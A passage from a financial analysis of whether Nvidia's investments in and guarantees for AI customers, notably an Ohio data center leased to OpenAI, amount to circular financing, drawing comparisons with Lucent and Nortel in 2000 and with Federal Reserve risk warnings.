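Nvidia's revenue would be false if the company had recorded sales of equipment that it had not delivered, that customers could return, or that it had no good reason to expect customers to pay for. Secret side agreements, large returns or restated accounts would be evidence of this, but none seems to have come to light.

Cash is a good test because it is harder to exaggerate than revenue. Nvidia's operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July, and it spent $42.4 billion, equal to about 24% of its revenue, on shares in other companies over the same period. If all of that money had come back as orders, Nvidia would still have generated $32 billion from its operations without it. This calculation subtracts too much, because some of the companies are suppliers rather than customers, and the customers also had other expenses, such as wages and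 buildings.

Nvidia's unpaid invoices are a better reason for suspicion. *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45 in the previous quarter. The average had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters. The amount customers owed rose 64% to $63 billion, while revenue rose only 18%. The increase in unpaid invoices was about $25 billion, or about 25% of sales in the period.

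Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, attributed the change to longer payment terms on large orders from certain investment-grade customers. OpenAI has no such rating, so the change does not look like hidden credit for OpenAI. Customers with strong finances will probably pay, but the longer terms show that Nvidia is giving more credit even to companies that could borrow elsewhere. The terms also make Nvidia's recent sales growth look better than its cash flow.

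Nvidia's profit is more open to the charge of circularity than its revenue is. Gains on its stakes in other companies made up about a sixth of its pre-tax income in the first half of the fiscal year. When a customer it has invested in raises money at a higher valuation, Nvidia can report a gain, even if the valuation rose partly because the customer had secured more of Nvidia's chips. Investors can avoid this problem by looking at operating income, which excludes those gains.

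None of this directly involves the Ohio data center, because Nvidia has not yet delivered equipment there. The accusation of false revenue is the weakest of those made against Nvidia.

### Is credit bringing sales forward?

Suppose OpenAI could have afforded a new campus out of its own revenue in 2032, and Nvidia's guarantee lets it open one in 2028. Nvidia makes a real sale four years early. If demand keeps growing, OpenAI will need another campus in 2032, and the early sale will do no harm. If it doesn't, Nvidia's sales will fall in 2032 because OpenAI will already have all the computing it can use.

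The Ohio guarantee almost certainly involves some circular financing, since its purpose is to let OpenAI lease a site sooner than its own credit would allow. Whether that is harmful depends on how quickly OpenAI gains customers.

One sign of trouble for Nvidia as a whole would be sales growing mainly among buyers that need credit. That seemed to be happening in the July quarter, when sales to hyperscalers (very large cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft and Google) rose 13% from the previous quarter, while other data-center sales rose 25%. Tunguz argued that these other buyers had weaker finances and that Nvidia would probably have to lend them more.

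The pattern reversed in the October quarter. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-center equipment and other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Compared with the July figures in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business* (Estrada, 2026), sales to hyperscalers grew about 23% and sales to other customers about 19%. Hyperscalers need the least help from Nvidia, but one quarter of faster growth does not settle whether the financing is circular.

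Nvidia does not publish how much of its business depends on customers it finances, so the share has to be estimated. Customers other than the hyperscalers accounted for 44% of data-center sales in October. That is probably too high an estimate for direct sales to financed customers, because the group includes governments and ordinary businesses that buy without Nvidia's help. Kress estimated that the leading AI labs would account for about 15% of data-center revenue in 2026. As a measure of the financed share, that is probably too low, because it leaves out the smaller cloud companies that Nvidia supports.

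Both figures also exclude the chips that hyperscalers buy to serve OpenAI. The hyperscalers could pay Nvidia for those chips even if OpenAI failed, but they would order fewer the next year.

Even so, Burry's claim that suppliers were funding almost all the customers does not fit these numbers. The hyperscalers bought more than half of Nvidia's data-center equipment, and they have large businesses of their own in advertising, software and cloud computing.

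### Who pays for the computing in the end?

The most useful evidence of end demand is the revenue of companies that sell AI to consumers and businesses. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion in revenue, and Anthropic earned most of it.

Anthropic's customers covered about 97% of its operating costs in that quarter, which makes it hard to argue that AI has no real buyers. Anthropic is weaker evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips, because it runs much of its work on Google's. OpenAI, the tenant in Ohio, still relies heavily on investors, and its customers covered about 48% of its operating costs.

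Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Free users may eventually bring in advertising revenue, but until then they add to computing costs.

Nvidia's sales are far larger than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. At the October quarter's pace, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-center equipment a year, while the two labs bring in about $108 billion at their third-quarter pace. If the equipment lasts five years, its buyers need about $86 billion a year to recover the price of one year's purchases, before paying for buildings, electricity and staff. The labs' revenue could cover roughly one year of Nvidia's sales, spread over five years. But if Nvidia sold the same amount every year, buyers would need to recover $430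 billion a year by the fifth year.

This calculation is unfair to Nvidia in one way, because Meta, Google and many others use its chips to improve products that already make money. But it does show that AI revenue has to keep growing fast, as it has so far, to support several more years of purchases at this rate.

As further evidence, Kress said in August that nearly 20 companies that run mainly on Nvidia's equipment had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, up from 13 two quarters earlier, Estrada reported. The trend is encouraging, but the revenues cannot simply be added up. Kress's examples included Together AI, which rents computing to other AI companies, so some of its revenue is those companies' spending. Another was Figma, which sells design software and had a large business before it added AI features.

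Kress also cited venture capital as a sign of strong demand. Investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and the companies spend roughly 70% of such money on computing. That is about $280 billion, well above the roughly $164 billion of data-center equipment that Nvidia sold in the two quarters to July, though some of it will pay for computing in later years or for other companies' chips. But venture funding fits the critics' case just as well, because it reflects what investors expect AI to earn rather than what customers are paying now. The funding total presumably also includes Nvidia's own $30 billion.

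Rental prices are more reassuring. H100 rents rose up to March 2026 while Nvidia was shipping large numbers of newer chips. If unused computing capacity had been building up, rents for older chips should have fallen. But some renters were spending investors' money, so high rents show demand for the machines without showing who ultimately paid.

There seems to be no reliable public measure of how much of the industry's computing capacity is in use. A customer with a long contract may pay for machines that sit idle, and a cloud company would report them as fully rented. Idle machines would be an early warning that credit had grown faster than demand, but outsiders might not see it until contracts came up for renewal.

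This evidence suggests that demand is real and growing rapidly, but investors are still covering a large part of the cost. Credit has brought some sales forward, and nobody can yet tell whether it has brought forward too many.

### The telecom suppliers of 2000

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent and Nortel, which made equipment for telephone and internet networks. In the late 1990s, new telecom companies raced to build networks, and their suppliers lent them money to buy the equipment.

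By the end of its 2000 fiscal year, Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 24% of its $33.8 billion in sales. Common estimates put Nortel's customer financing at about $3.1 billion, or 10% of its sales. Both figures include credit that customers had not yet used.

| | Lucent, 2000 | Nortel, 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $33.8 billion | $30.3 billion | $463 billion at the quarter's pace |
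| Support promised to customers | $8.1 billion | About $3.1 billion | Up to $118 billion in guarantees |
| Support as a share of sales | 24% | 10% | 25% |

By this measure, Nvidia's guarantees are as large as Lucent's customer financing was. They would be less than 1% of its sales without the Ohio deal and its recent guarantees for other companies. In November 2025, Nvidia told analysts that it was unlike Lucent because it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue, but that claim has been much harder to defend since August.

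The telecom boom ended when investors stopped funding the new carriers. Many of the carriers had borrowed heavily and had few customers, and most of the fiber they had laid was carrying no traffic. As the carriers failed, Lucent and Nortel lost money on their loans to them, lost future orders, and had to compete with nearly new equipment from bankrupt customers. Lucent lost $16 billion in its 2001 fiscal year and Nortel lost $27 billion in 2001. Falling sales and write-downs of overpriced acquisitions caused more of these losses than bad loans did.

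Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a wireless carrier, show how customer loans can also lead to false sales. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and a court later found that Lucent, to meet its own revenue targets, had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed any. The Securities and Exchange Commission separately accused Lucent of improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in 2000. Nobody has produced similar evidence against Nvidia, and the published Ohio contract does not oblige OpenAI to buy equipment on any schedule.

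Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent was. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2000, so its customer financing equaled nearly seven years of profit. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so its guarantees equal less than two quarters of profit. This is the largest difference between the two companies, though a supplier's profit is highest during a boom. Lucent had earned about four times as much in fiscal 1999 as it did in fiscal 2000.

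Nvidia's main customers are stronger too, but less so than they were. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026. That is more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they have to rely more on debt, leases and outside investors. The paper also estimates that spending on the US data-center buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the telecom boom. A mistake proportionally similar to the telecom companies' would therefore cost the economy more.

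Lucent's loans also differed from Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio. Lucent lent customers the cash to buy its equipment, while in Ohio somebody else still has to finance the chips. Reletting or selling the buildings should reduce what Nvidia owes, whereas Lucent's borrowers often had little of value left to recover.

That protection is real but easy to overstate. Other carriers could have used much of the failed telecom companies' fiber, just as other AI companies could use the Ohio campus, but too much fiber was for sale at once. The telecom precedent is therefore little help in judging whether Nvidia's current sales are genuine, but it does show that supplier credit can lose value when a whole industry has built too much.

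### How closely the risks are linked

If OpenAI failed, Nvidia, SB Energy and SoftBank would all lose money at once, so holding stakes in several of the companies does little to spread the risk.

The US Federal Reserve described this pattern as a "circular financing" dynamic in its November *Financial Stability Report*. Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips to help AI companies buy them, and they frequently own shares in the same companies, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). The Fed warned that the designers could lose much more in a downturn than the liabilities shown on their balance sheets.

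*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies, including Nvidia. That total is a poor measure of circular financing. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates from company filings that guarantees for other companies made up only $115 billion, about 4% of the total. Most of the rest was the seven companies' own leases and orders.

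Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee after the date of those filings. Adding it brings the guarantees to $220 billion, still only about 7% of the larger total. But the Ohio guarantee, which covers a single tenant, then makes up almost half of all the guarantees that the seven companies have given to others.

Outside investors are exposed too. Lichtenberg reported that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-center debt, and that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, utilities and related borrowers. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that selloffs can get worse when investors do not know who holds the risk. Of the 23 market participants the Fed surveyed in September and October, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring.

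A recent regulatory change could spread the risk further. In July, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that certain data-center debt falls outside the rules that make sponsors of asset-backed debt keep part of the risk, according to Fortune. Selling the debt to more investors would reduce each investor's potential loss. But the companies arranging the loans would have less reason to be careful, because they would lose less if a tenant failed.

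The criticism that the deal concentrates risk has the best evidence, because it follows from contracts and shareholdings that the companies have disclosed. Strong AI demand would make a loss less likely, but Nvidia, SoftBank and SB Energy would all still depend on OpenAI as the tenant. SB Energy has yet to borrow most of the money for the Ohio data center, so it is too early to know how much banks, insurers and bond funds will depend on OpenAI too.
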